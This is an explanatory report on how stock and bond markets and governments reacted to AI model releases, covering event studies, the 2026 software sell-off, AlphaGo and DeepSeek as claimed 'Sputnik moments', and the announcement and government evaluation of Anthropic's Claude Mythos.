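Investors have more reason than most people to keep up with AI, because they lose money when they misjudge it. News is priced in when market prices already reflect it, so prices should not move when it arrives. If investors had anticipated the course of AI progress soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, later models would barely have moved prices. One could then argue that other attentive people, including officials, had probably anticipated it too.

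Prices can still move on news that investors expected but weren't certain of. Suppose a company will be worth $120 billion if its next model is strong and $80 billion if it is weak, and investors think a strong model is 90 percent likely. The company is worth $116 billion before the release. A strong model adds $4 billion, while a weak one takes away $36 billion. Over many such releases, the frequent small gains and rare large losses cancel out. If prices keep moving in the same direction, investors have probably been underestimating something.

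### How an event study works

Share prices change every day for many reasons, so economists use event studies to estimate how much of a change is due to one piece of news. They pick the date on which investors learned the news and estimate the share's normal return, which is what it would have earned that day without the news. They then subtract the normal return from the actual one. For example, if a share usually moves twice as far as the whole market, and the market falls 1 percent, the share's normal return is a loss of 2 percent. If the share fell 10 percent that day, the news accounts for about 8 percentage points of the fall.

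She can check whether the difference is due to chance by repeating the calculation for randomly chosen dates. The hardest decision is how many days to include. Investors may hear about a model before its release or take weeks to see what it means, but a longer window also lets in more unrelated news.

### Shares after ChatGPT and later models

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 surprised investors. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) had an AI model judge, for each of 19,265 work tasks, whether a tool like ChatGPT, perhaps with some further development, could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. They used millions of public employee profiles to estimate each company's exposure, meaning how much of its workforce did such tasks. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed companies returned over 0.4 percentage points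 a day more than shares in the least exposed. In a revised version, they put the difference over the two weeks at 5 percent.

The first version also followed prices until the end of March 2023, when the gap was more than 9 percent. Investors therefore took weeks to work out what ChatGPT meant for these companies, even though anyone could try it on the first day. They expected only some industries to benefit. Publishing and computing shares rose in the first two weeks, while finance and transportation shares fell.

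Later models had smaller effects. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure how closely each company's share price followed growth in AI use. It then examined 29 releases by five leading developers. In the five trading days after a release, shares that followed this growth most closely outperformed those that followed it least by 1.7 percent. The difference shrank to 0.9 percent, with weaker statistical support, after adjusting for other known influences on returns, such as company size.

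If investors had fully priced in AI progress, the same kind of company should not keep outperforming. These companies outperformed by 0.60 percent a week over the whole period, but they also did so by 0.34 percent a week in weeks without a major release. Some of the gain may be compensation for risk, and some may come from AI news between releases.

The best evidence for the skeptic comes from the July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which examines 30 major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Around these releases, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mostly behaved as it did around random dates. So did shares in Nvidia, which makes chips that several of these labs use. New models seem to move value between companies more than they change the value of the whole market.

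### Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell sharply a week after DeepSeek released a capable, inexpensive model. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reports that they fell 17 percent in one day, the largest one-day loss in value for any American company until then. Even if Nvidia's shares normally moved twice as far as the market and the market fell 2 percent that day, the market's decline would explain only 4 of those 17 points. Fortune (2025) reports that shares of the chip company Broadcom fell over 19 percent and the American-listed shares of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell more than 15 percent.

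Investors sold because they feared more competition and because a cheap model made it less certain that AI companies would keep buying as many expensive chips. Better AI can therefore lower a share price if it changes who is likely to profit.

The largest market reaction came a week after the model's release, so an event study that looked only at the release date would have missed it. The model was probably in line with existing trends, and investors seem to have responded when they all started paying attention at once, as Americans did after Sputnik.

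### The software sell-off of 2026

A year later, an even smaller technical step preceded a larger loss. In mid-January 2026, Anthropic gave subscribers a preview of Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. According to Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, Anthropic published 11 free plugins on 30 January that adapt Cowork to particular kinds of work. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reports that some investors saw the tool as a possible replacement for software that many businesses pay for.

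On Tuesday 3 February, the S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4 percent. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reports that the selling began with companies that provide legal services or data, such as LegalZoom and Thomson Reuters, and then spread across the sector. The index slipped again on Wednesday, its sixth straight daily loss. Losses over those six days totaled about $830 billion, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

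The plugins cannot explain all of this, because the six trading days ending on 4 February began on 28 January, two days before Anthropic published them. WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026) reports that Salesforce, one of the largest software companies, had already lost about 45 percent of its value in twelve months. Investors had been worrying about the industry for some time, and the plugins gave them a concrete reason to sell.

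Estimates of the total loss depend on the start date. Axios' *AI wiped out $400 billion this week* (2026) covers a single week, while a later Axios article reports that AI agents erased $2 trillion in ten weeks. Fortune (2026) cites J.P. Morgan for the same $2 trillion by mid-February. Dubach gives that total alongside a 32 percent fall in a software fund since the previous September, so part of the $2 trillion probably predates the plugins.

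Software share prices then recovered almost completely. Hargreaves Lansdown's *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven "SaaSpocalypse"?* (2026) tracked the software companies in the S&P 500, weighting them equally. Their average share price fell 27 percent from the start of the year to its low on 10 April, while the S&P 500 never fell more than 7 percent. About nine months after the February sell-off, software shares had recovered around 94 percent of the loss. CNA's *Software stocks bounce back* (2026) reports a faster rebound in a large software fund, which rose nearly 42 percent from its April low by early June.

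This looks like an overreaction, and some analysts called it one at the time. S&P Global quotes Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush, who thought investors were assuming an "extremely overblown" doomsday for software companies. Share prices later rebounded, but largely because analysts forecast higher profits. The typical software share in Hargreaves Lansdown's group cost 26.6 times the company's expected annual profit at the start of the year, 17.5 times at the April low, and 16.7 times after the rebound. Investors were still paying much less for each dollar of expected profit, presumably because they still doubted how long the profits would last.

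Dubach describes another oddity, which he credits to Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya. Investors were marking down the companies that spend most on AI, in case the spending earned little, and software companies, in case AI replaced them. Dubach says these fears cannot both be true. But a share price averages over possible futures, so both groups of shares can fall if weak AI and software-destroying AI both come to seem more likely. AI could also destroy software companies' profits without making its developers rich, if competition keeps the price of AI low.

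### Why expected transformative AI should raise interest rates

Share prices reflect both future profits and how much investors value money they will receive later. US government bonds pay fixed sums, so their prices mainly reflect how much investors value later payments. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and keeps it until the final payment, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

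Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, worked out what should happen to interest rates if investors expected AI to make people vastly richer or to kill them. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. Borrowers would have to offer more interest to persuade anyone to lend, so the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, would rise in both cases. In a simple textbook version,

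r = δ + p + γg

where r is the real interest rate, δ is people's ordinary impatience, p is the annual probability of extinction, and g is the expected growth in what people consume. The last term, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 2, a common assumption, raising expected growth from 2 to 5 percent a year raises the interest rate by 6 percentage points. An extra 1 percent annual risk of extinction raises it by one point. Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more when they cannot tell how well off they will be.

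In an online post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in that time, or they were badly underestimating how soon it might come. The level of interest rates cannot show which explanation is right.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in yields instead of their level. Long-term yields fell around the 30 releases they studied, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so changes in expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

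To test whether chance could have produced this, they drew random dates 5,000 times. They also divided the releases by how predictions changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Its users moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases were unrelated to yields, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

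| Releases | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 around which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 around which forecasters expected it later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

Yields fell mainly around releases that made AI progress look faster. The evidence for this is fairly strong over the shorter window and weaker over the longer one. Another test, which assumes less about the timing of releases but has to leave out the most recent ones, gave weaker results overall. Removing any one release changed little, but removing certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. In the finding's favor, the original 2025 version by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and yields showed the same general pattern around 2025 releases that made progress look faster.

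The fall in yields is puzzling because faster progress should raise them. On a simple model, yields fell after the average release as if investors had lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. The fall would also fit a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. But a lower perceived risk of extinction cannot fully explain the market's response. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should not alter the ratio between their prices, yet the ratio did change for bonds with long maturities.

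Other economists have proposed explanations for falling yields in which investors expect *more* growth. AI's gains might go mostly to wealthy people, who save a large share of their income and would buy more bonds, pushing yields down. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also argues that falling yields need not mean lower hopes for growth. In related work, its contributor Howard Kung suggests that AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of models whose developers keep the weights private but rose around the release of models with published weights. Inferring a growth forecast from these yields therefore requires choosing among several explanations.

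The consistency of the fall matters more here than its direction, because if investors had already judged the pace of AI correctly, new models would have raised yields about as often as they lowered them. Instead, investors seem to have kept learning from new models for three years after ChatGPT. But long-term yields often move by a tenth of a percentage point in an ordinary week, so no single release would have seemed like a shock to someone watching the bond market.

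### Prices after Claude Mythos and in the autumn of 2026

Software shares reached their April low within days of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, a model able to find serious security flaws in widely used software. Cybersecurity companies did well in the following months. The Spokesman-Review's *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI’s grip* reports that a cybersecurity fund reached an all-time high on 19 May. When Hargreaves Lansdown analysed a group of cybersecurity shares, they had risen by an average of 66 percent since the start of the year.

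It is impossible to tell how much of the gains over weeks and months came from Mythos and how much from good earnings or the general recovery. But the gains are consistent with what investors were saying. CNA quotes Doug Rogers, a portfolio manager, who expected the security company Palo Alto Networks to be able to charge more as the number of threats grew.

Software shares rose despite September's calls to slow AI development. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reported new highs for the year on 6 October, less than four weeks after Amodei's appeal and within days of a pause in training at OpenAI. In late November, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, reported that software and chip shares had performed about equally well since January, after a sharp turn in investors'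 views. Neither of these broad price movements measures how investors reacted to a particular event.

### Profits are not national security

The cybersecurity shares show why we cannot infer a government's likely response from stock prices. Share prices reflect expected profits and which companies will earn them. A more dangerous model can raise a security company's share price while giving defense officials a serious problem. The worst outcomes are even harder to infer from prices, because nobody can collect on an investment that pays out after human extinction.

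Investors may have taken AI progress into account even when officials have not. If fund managers are like the CIA analysts who expected a Soviet satellite before the 1957 launch, stable prices after a new model's release show only that a well-informed minority was ready for it. A sharp fall in prices is more informative because it shows that even people paid to follow AI can be surprised.

But such a fall does not have to lead to mobilization. The worst of the software sell-off was sudden, and the idea that AI might replace a product was easy to understand. Investors saw a threat to software companies' income, though, and a government has little reason to treat cheaper legal research as a danger to the country.

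Falling stock prices could still help turn an AI event into a Sputnik-like shock if officials judge the public mood by the news, as Michael thought they did in 1957. People can understand a headline about a one-day loss of nearly $600 billion without knowing anything about AI models, and the loss may have done more than the model itself to make politicians notice DeepSeek.

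## Case studies of two claimed AI Sputnik moments: AlphaGo and DeepSeek

Two AI events have a better claim than most to be called "Sputnik moments". In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. Both caused great excitement, but it is much less clear that either led a government to do something it would not have done anyway.

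### What AlphaGo showed, and who saw it

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround each other's stones. The possible positions outnumber the atoms in the known universe, so a program cannot win by checking every line of play. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) describes how AlphaGo combined several methods. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program could search only the lines that looked worthwhile. It then improved by playing against itself.

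In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion who had expected to win easily, by four games to one. The match was a capability demonstration, which shows the public that an AI system can do something people had thought it couldn't. In *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee writes that more than 280 million people in China watched, about a fifth of the population, while most Americans barely noticed. He calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" and says the country caught AI fever overnight. He also concedes that the buzz "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik, though people who repeat the phrase often leave this out. He headed a venture capital fund in Beijing, so he had a financial interest in China's enthusiasm for AI.

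In May 2017, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, a Chinese teenager who was then the top Go player. This time the Chinese public saw much less of the match, because the authorities forbade websites to cover it live in any form, including text commentary and photographs. Gabriele de Seta suggests they feared that a Chinese player's loss to an American company's program would hurt national pride. The result was also less surprising by then. Quartz reports that Ke Jie wrote before the match that the future belonged to AI.

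In 2017, Chinese officials prevented the kind of press outcry that had helped prompt the U.S. response to Sputnik in 1957. Any influence the second match had on policy must therefore have come through the officials and their advisers.

### Whether AlphaGo caused China's AI plan

On 20 July 2017, less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan describes AI as a "new focus of international competition" in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year. The target for 2020 was 150 billion yuan, roughly ten times the industry's output in 2017. These targets are for industry output, not state spending.

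The direct evidence for AlphaGo's influence is thin. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Quartz reports that two unnamed professors thought the Go defeats played a role, and Axios (2017) repeats the Sputnik comparison. All three relay the same *New York Times* story, so they count as one piece of evidence. The professors were well placed to know, but as government advisers on AI, they also had reason to favor an account in which officials suddenly recognized the importance of their field.

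The dates, most of which come from Ding, show that planning began before AlphaGo's first famous match.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | "Internet Plus", a national digital strategy, includes AI as a minor item |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science and technology "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI |
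| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion fund for AI |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues its national plan |

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that AI was only the eleventh item in the 2015 strategy. But according to the three-year plan's own text, its purpose was to carry out that strategy, and it aimed for an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan by 2018. AlphaGo therefore cannot have started Chinese planning for AI.

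The Lee Sedol match could have raised AI's priority, since it fell within the roughly two years in which AI went from the eleventh item in one strategy to a megaproject of its own. But AI was not on the list of megaprojects in July 2016, where one would expect it if the match had alarmed the leadership that March. Officials may have settled the list before the match, but adding AI seven months later looks more like gradual persuasion than sudden alarm. The Ke Jie match is an even weaker explanation, because AI already had its megaproject and two months is very little time to write a national plan that several ministries have to agree on.

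People close to the plan gave other reasons for it. Pan Yunhe belonged to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which had proposed "Artificial Intelligence 2.0". When he made the case for the idea in 2016, he presented AlphaGo as one breakthrough among several. He thought the spread of sensors, networks and data, along with demand from industry and cities, mattered more than advances in research. He also thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years.

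*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explained China's AI plan twelve days after its release without mentioning AlphaGo. Rogier Creemers called the plan a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", because it had many loosely connected aims, while Apollo had one. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the driving force was the science ministry, which was losing influence and tied AI to nearly all its other programs. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology firms invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

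A later paper by researchers at 12 Chinese institutions, several of whom had worked on the plan, gives the plan's period as 2015 to 2030, according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020). Insiders may therefore date the work from 2015, although those may only be the years the plan covers.

AlphaGo most likely helped people who already wanted a national AI plan get a bigger one, or get it sooner. Von Braun and the Army used Sputnik in much the same way. Some version of the plan almost certainly would have appeared before long without the matches, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much of it would have appeared in July 2017.

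### What was new about DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1, and performed about as well. On 26 January, the day before Nvidia's record fall, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on X.

DeepSeek startled people with its low training cost. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts's early 2025 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, gives a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built. The commentary compares this with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 14 times as much. But the $5.6 million leaves out hardware, staff and the experiments before the final training run. Someone who read that a Chinese company had matched OpenAI for under $6 million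 would have learned something important but got an exaggerated idea of it.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a license that lets anyone download, change and sell the model, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private. R1 was Chinese, and until then, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, most people thought American companies had a decisive lead because they could afford enormous numbers of advanced chips, which export controls denied to China.

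R1 was about as capable as one would have expected. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, the columnist Kenan Malik (2025) judged it neither faster nor cleverer than the leading American chatbots. He cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims in response to 30 percent of questions and gave no answer to 53 percent. The averages for ten leading chatbots were 40 and 22 percent. Roberts adds that Western companies had already tried many of DeepSeek's methods. People had misjudged who could build such a model and how cheaply.

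### Objections to calling it a Sputnik moment

Yasir Atalan, who wrote the CSIS commentary, rejected the comparison within weeks, as did Roberts and Malik. Roberts saw little evidence that China was overtaking the United States. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's H800 chips, which it bought before the United States restricted their sale in October 2023, so the controls had not yet taken full effect. DeepSeek's founder had said that access to chips was the company's biggest problem. American companies could also copy DeepSeek's published methods and run them with far more computing power.

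Atalan noted that the Soviets built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and publicly available research. He also thought AI was a race in which each side keeps building on the other's work, so no single release could settle it. He doubted the investors' reasoning because if training becomes cheaper, more companies will train models, and total demand for chips may rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

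Malik attributed the panic to where the model came from, arguing that people would have celebrated it without the tumult if an American university had built it. He also thought the model frightened Silicon Valley because a cheap competitor that could do much the same thing made AI look less miraculous.

These are good reasons why Americans should not have been alarmed, but they do not show that Americans were calm. Historians could make a similar list for 1957. Roberts defines a genuine Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities. Sputnik barely meets that definition, because the Soviets were ahead in heavy rockets but behind in much else. Malik's argument about Chinese origins even supports the comparison with Sputnik, because it implies that people saw a commercial product as a threat to American standing.

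Atalan's and Roberts's points about chips and copying are stronger because they affect what a government could usefully do. In 1957 the United States had no satellite, and it took almost four months to launch one. In January 2025 American companies already sold a model as good as R1 and could study R1's weights on the day of its release, so the United States did not need to catch up. The US government could also slow DeepSeek down by limiting its access to chips.

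### American policy after DeepSeek

The first official response was mild. On 27 January President Trump urged American companies to compete harder, saying that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call" for industry, and he welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Several federal agencies and states soon banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it agreed to let sales resume, which it probably would not have done if it believed it had just seen a Chinese Sputnik.

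The largest promise of money came from companies, before the alarm over DeepSeek. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI data centers. DeepSeek had released R1 the day before, and hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of it.

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July. Common Dreams reports that the plan contains more than 90 measures and that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, argued that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. The plan would have appeared that summer even without DeepSeek. Trump had ordered it on 23 January, four days before the market fell, and had given his staff 180 days. The order replaced the Biden administration's AI policy, which Republicans had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal.

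DeepSeek may have influenced the plan's contents. The plan encourages American companies to publish model weights and directs a government testing center to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Atalan had recommended support for open models in January with DeepSeek in mind. But many American companies and researchers had been asking for the same thing for years, so R1 probably strengthened their case but was not the only reason they succeeded.

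The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 used much grander language, describing the country as in a race for global technological dominance. Its comparison with the Manhattan Project was a natural one because the order put the Department of Energy in charge, which runs laboratories that began as part of that project. The department was to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform for AI-assisted research, and to try to show a first working version within 270 days.

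An executive order can direct how agencies use their existing money and powers, but only Congress can provide new money. The Genesis order therefore made its tasks depend on available funds. A mobilization on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost around $120 billion a year at its peak. As signed, the order set up a program for using AI in science. It gave the department authority to coordinate its own laboratories and work with companies, but no new power over the companies that build frontier models.

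A congressional commission had already recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI about two months before DeepSeek released R1. The commission wanted the country to race for AGI itself, whereas the Genesis order, which came ten months after R1, had a different aim. Washington was therefore using the language of mobilization before R1, and it continued to do so afterward without the spending or control that this language implies.

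### How the two events compare

| Test | AlphaGo | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | Yes in 2016, much less so in 2017 | Yes, for investors and many analysts |
| Concentrated in days or weeks | Each match was, but they were 14 months apart | Yes |
| Understandable to non-experts | Yes | Yes, though the best-known cost figure misled people |
| Read as a threat to security or standing | Probably, by some officials and their advisers | Yes, by many commentators |
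| Followed by state action that would not otherwise have come then | Possibly, since the 2017 plan may have come sooner or been larger | Only small restrictions |

Neither event was a Sputnik-like shock. Even people who use the phrase for AlphaGo disagree about when it happened, whereas the original Sputnik shock is easily dated to 4 October 1957. Ding places the AlphaGo turning point in March 2016, while the South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* describes the Ke Jie match as the Sputnik-like moment.

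DeepSeek resembled Sputnik more closely than AlphaGo did in everything except the government's response. One explanation is that AI was still a minor part of Chinese strategy when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so a startling event could raise its priority considerably. When R1 came out, the American government already saw AI as a contest with China, and private companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, so there was much less room for alarm to increase the effort. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and China's habit of writing national plans may explain the difference just as well. But if the first explanation is right, the longer a government has treated AI as a priority, the less likely a startling new model is to change its course, unless the model calls for a different kind of response.

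### Roberts's two routes to a real one

Roberts thought the United States could still have a true Sputnik moment, and he described two ways it might happen.

One would be slow. While American companies concentrated on building ever larger models, he argued, most Chinese companies were competing to sell cheap ones and put them to use. China already led in installing industrial robots, building "smart cities" and working AI into business. If these advantages compounded, American officials could gradually realize that they had chosen the wrong path. This would be a serious defeat, but it would be a Sputnik-like shock only if something made many officials notice the gap at the same time. That might be a set of trade figures, or a war in which one side's factories plainly outproduced the other's. The shock would then come years after the gap opened.

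The other route is sudden. Chinese scientists, with national and local government support, were exploring alternatives such as AI modeled on the brain. If one of these worked, China could pull ahead with a method that American companies had neglected and could not quickly copy. That would remove the main reason DeepSeek left Washington with so little to do, and it might also be a true discontinuity.

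There has been little sign of it. The 2017 plan already made brain-inspired AI a priority, according to Elsa Kania's part of the brief by Creemers and colleagues, but DeepSeek succeeded with large language models, the same basic technology American companies use. Roberts also saw hints in early 2025 that the American approach was reaching its limits. But the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at close to its earlier rate, which weakens his reason for expecting an alternative to win soon. The continued rise does not rule out a breakthrough by an alternative, but one that outsiders could see coming would not be much of a surprise.

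### What the label is worth by now

Commentators keep announcing new Sputnik moments. In August 2017, CNAS's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* suggested that AlphaGo might have been the second Sputnik. On 2 July 2026, after both AlphaGo and DeepSeek had been called Sputnik moments, Leah Siskind's Washington Examiner opinion piece *China's Sputnik moment* described an AI model trained in China as today's equivalent of the satellite.

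Repeated use of the label "Sputnik moment" makes it weaker evidence of a real shock. If 5 percent of major AI events are real Sputnik-like shocks, and commentators apply the label to 95 percent of those and 10 percent of the other events, a labeled event has a one-in-three chance of being a real shock. If they apply it to half of the other events, the chance falls to 9 percent, not far above the 5 percent for an event picked at random. These percentages are invented, but commentators have clearly been using the label more freely.

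People who use the label are often also asking for something. According to its headline, Siskind's piece explains how Trump can win the AI race where Biden failed, and Atalan warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a Sputnik moment if Washington did not change its policies on chips and open models. Some of the people who raised the alarm in 1957 wanted something too, and they still helped push the government to act. A sudden flood of Sputnik comparisons could therefore contribute to a shock if officials mistake it for public alarm. To tell whether a shock has happened, it is better to ignore the comparisons and check whether the event was followed by budgets, laws or new agencies that no one had ordered beforehand.

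## Case study of 2026: Claude Mythos and the events that followed

DeepSeek's R1 led to little new American policy, even though it came from a rival country. Claude Mythos, an American model, did alarm Washington. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but considered it too good at breaking into computers to release to the public. Within ten weeks the US government had ordered a classified testing program for such models and had temporarily forced two of Anthropic's products off the market. These events are the best recent test of whether a capability demonstration can still shock a government.

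### What Anthropic announced and withheld

On 7 April Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

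Anthropic limited the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before anyone else had a comparable model. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

Hardly anyone could therefore check the claims, and Anthropic stood to gain from them. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Anthropic planned to charge its partners once the free usage ran out. Anthropic also said in the announcement that the United States and its allies needed a decisive lead in AI, a view that an American AI company would want its government to hold.

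### The 32-step attack

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides an independent check. AISI tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

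Because of the threshold effect, a moderate improvement from 16 steps to 22 sounds like a new kind of danger when it takes the number of successes from zero to three. The scores also suggest that some steps were much harder than others. If all 32 had been equally hard and independent, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 22 percent of the time, so Opus 4.6 should have succeeded about twice in its ten attempts. It never did, which could be bad luck, but could also mean that it kept getting stuck in the same places and Mythos had learned to get past them.

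Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos would still have had all three successes about one time in ten. Later tests make chance a poor explanation. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

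The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended companies, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### How far Mythos was above the trend

Anthropic called the model's hacking skills a leap, but general measures showed hardly any leap. When AISI calculated the doubling time in METR's data on software tasks, including Mythos shortened the estimate only from 4.2 months to 4. Claude Fable 5, a close relative that followed in June, scored half a point above the trend line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's tasks were too short to measure Mythos properly, so the gain could be larger than METR's data show, but the Epoch index does not suggest that it was.

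Mythos was further ahead in hacking. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. AISI could not reliably estimate this length for either model, because its test suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

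A rough estimate of Mythos's lead over the trend is still possible. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a time horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon for Mythos was about eight hours, it was 30 times as long. At the February rate, that gain would have taken about 23 months, but it took a little over six. By this estimate, Mythos was less than a year and a half ahead of schedule. That probably overstates its lead, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released. AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of schedule.

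Mythos was therefore close to a shock without a discontinuity. Its general ability was roughly what the trend predicted, and its hacking ability was ahead of the trend, but not by many years. It caused alarm because the gain was enough for a model to carry out a whole attack by itself, and because Anthropic said so publicly. GPT-5.5 soon matched the first version of Mythos on the 32-step attack, with 3 successes in 10 attempts, so a second company was reaching the same level at about the same time.

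### From the bank meeting to the June order

Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with American officials before the public announcement. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted to be sure that the banks were protecting themselves against Mythos and similar models. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easier to arrange than "summons" suggests. The Bank of Canada met with Canadian banks about Mythos that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning something similar.

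Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out." Anthropic's announcement had presented the decision to hold it back as the company's own. If Hassett was right, the government was influencing the release of an AI model before it had any formal procedure for doing so.

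A formal procedure took eight weeks. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying that he did not want to "get in the way of" the American lead in AI. The order he signed on 2 June was weaker than an earlier draft. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico, the draft asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The final version reduced this to 30 days.

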